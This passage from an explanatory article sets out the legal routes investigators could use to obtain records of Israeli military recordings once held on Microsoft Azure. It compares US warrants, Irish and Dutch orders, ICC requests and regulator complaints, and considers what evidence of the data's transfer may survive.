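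This request could do more to preserve evidence than the Irish complaint about the phone calls, because the app's data is reportedly still in the Netherlands. But the publicity has given Israel a reason to move the data.

### What each route could reach

The table assumes that Microsoft could decrypt the recordings, though whether the army held the only keys is not publicly known. The table omits European production orders because they applied only from August 2026 and cannot be used to obtain data that a provider holds for a foreign army.

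| Route | Before the transfer | After the transfer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant | Recordings, logs and business records that Microsoft controlled | Surviving logs and business records | Prosecutors need evidence of a US crime and the will to investigate an ally |
| Mutual legal assistance from the US | The same, through the Justice Department | The same | The department could refuse on security grounds |
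| Irish order | Recordings in Ireland, about 1% of the total, and Microsoft Ireland's records | Microsoft Ireland's contracts, emails and quota records | Irish police have little jurisdiction of their own, so another authority would probably have to ask |
| Dutch order | Most of the recordings | Records that Microsoft's Dutch companies hold; separately, the permit app's data | Israel could claim immunity, and the Dutch companies might not control the data |
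| ICC request to Ireland or the Netherlands | Whatever Irish or Dutch law could reach | The same, with fewer recordings or none | Israel disputes the court's jurisdiction, and requests have no deadline |
| Data protection regulator | Personal data on European servers and information from Microsoft | Information about the transfer; separately, the permit app's data | The GDPR may not cover the army, and the regulator's secrecy duties could keep evidence from prosecutors |

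Before the transfer, a Dutch order was the most direct way to get the recordings, but prosecutors had very little time. Microsoft and the Israeli military had answered the reporters' questions before publication, so they knew about the story before any prosecutor who first read it on 6 August. A preservation order that day might have required Microsoft to keep a copy even if the military removed its own. Microsoft would probably have objected to the cost of copying thousands of terabytes, and prosecutors would have needed to narrow the order to particular accounts.

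Microsoft may have held some leftover files after August. Its standard terms normally let it keep a departing customer's data for up to 180 days. If those terms applied to the subscriptions it disabled in September, it would probably have deleted anything left by the end of March 2026. Investigators could still ask Microsoft to confirm what it deleted and when.

Another provider may now hold the recordings themselves. The ICCL says they went to Israel, while Microsoft's summary mentions public reports that the ministry planned to move them to a competing cloud platform. Both could be true if the competitor's data centre is in Israel. If the new provider is American and controls the data, a US warrant could reach the data in Israel. Dutch and Irish authorities would have lost the advantage of having it on their territory.

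The best remaining evidence for investigators in Europe is probably about the transfer. Cloud companies commonly charge customers for data that leaves their systems, so Microsoft's August 2025 bills might show how much the army moved and when. The quota request could identify the Israeli official who made it, the employee who approved it and the reason given. These records could help establish what Microsoft knew and might lead investigators to witnesses, but they would not prove what was on the recordings or who listened to them before a strike.

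An ICC request to Ireland for these records would face fewer legal obstacles than most other routes. The court has been investigating alleged crimes in the Palestinian territories since 2021, so Ireland would not need to open its own case. Bills and quota approvals belong to Microsoft, which weakens any claim that they are Israeli state property. US sanctions on the court could still deter American staff from helping.

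American prosecutors have broader powers over Microsoft but are less likely to use them. The US War Crimes Act can apply to a killing when the victim is American, and US citizens have died in Gaza and the West Bank. But no public evidence links those deaths to data on Azure, and the US administration has sanctioned the ICC partly for investigating Israel.

Of these routes, only complaints to the two regulators, which can compel answers, are publicly known to have been tried. Investors and legal groups have asked Microsoft directly. In July 2025, 60 investors holding $80 million in shares urged it to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced a second letter from a coalition of legal groups, sent on 7 December 2026, a year after the first. The groups want the full factual findings that they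 say Microsoft promised. In August 2025, the company promised to share its findings with the public, but its three published accounts leave out nearly all the detail a prosecutor would need.

No US warrant, mutual legal assistance request, Irish or Dutch criminal order or ICC request for the Azure records has become public. Authorities usually keep such demands secret, so one may exist.
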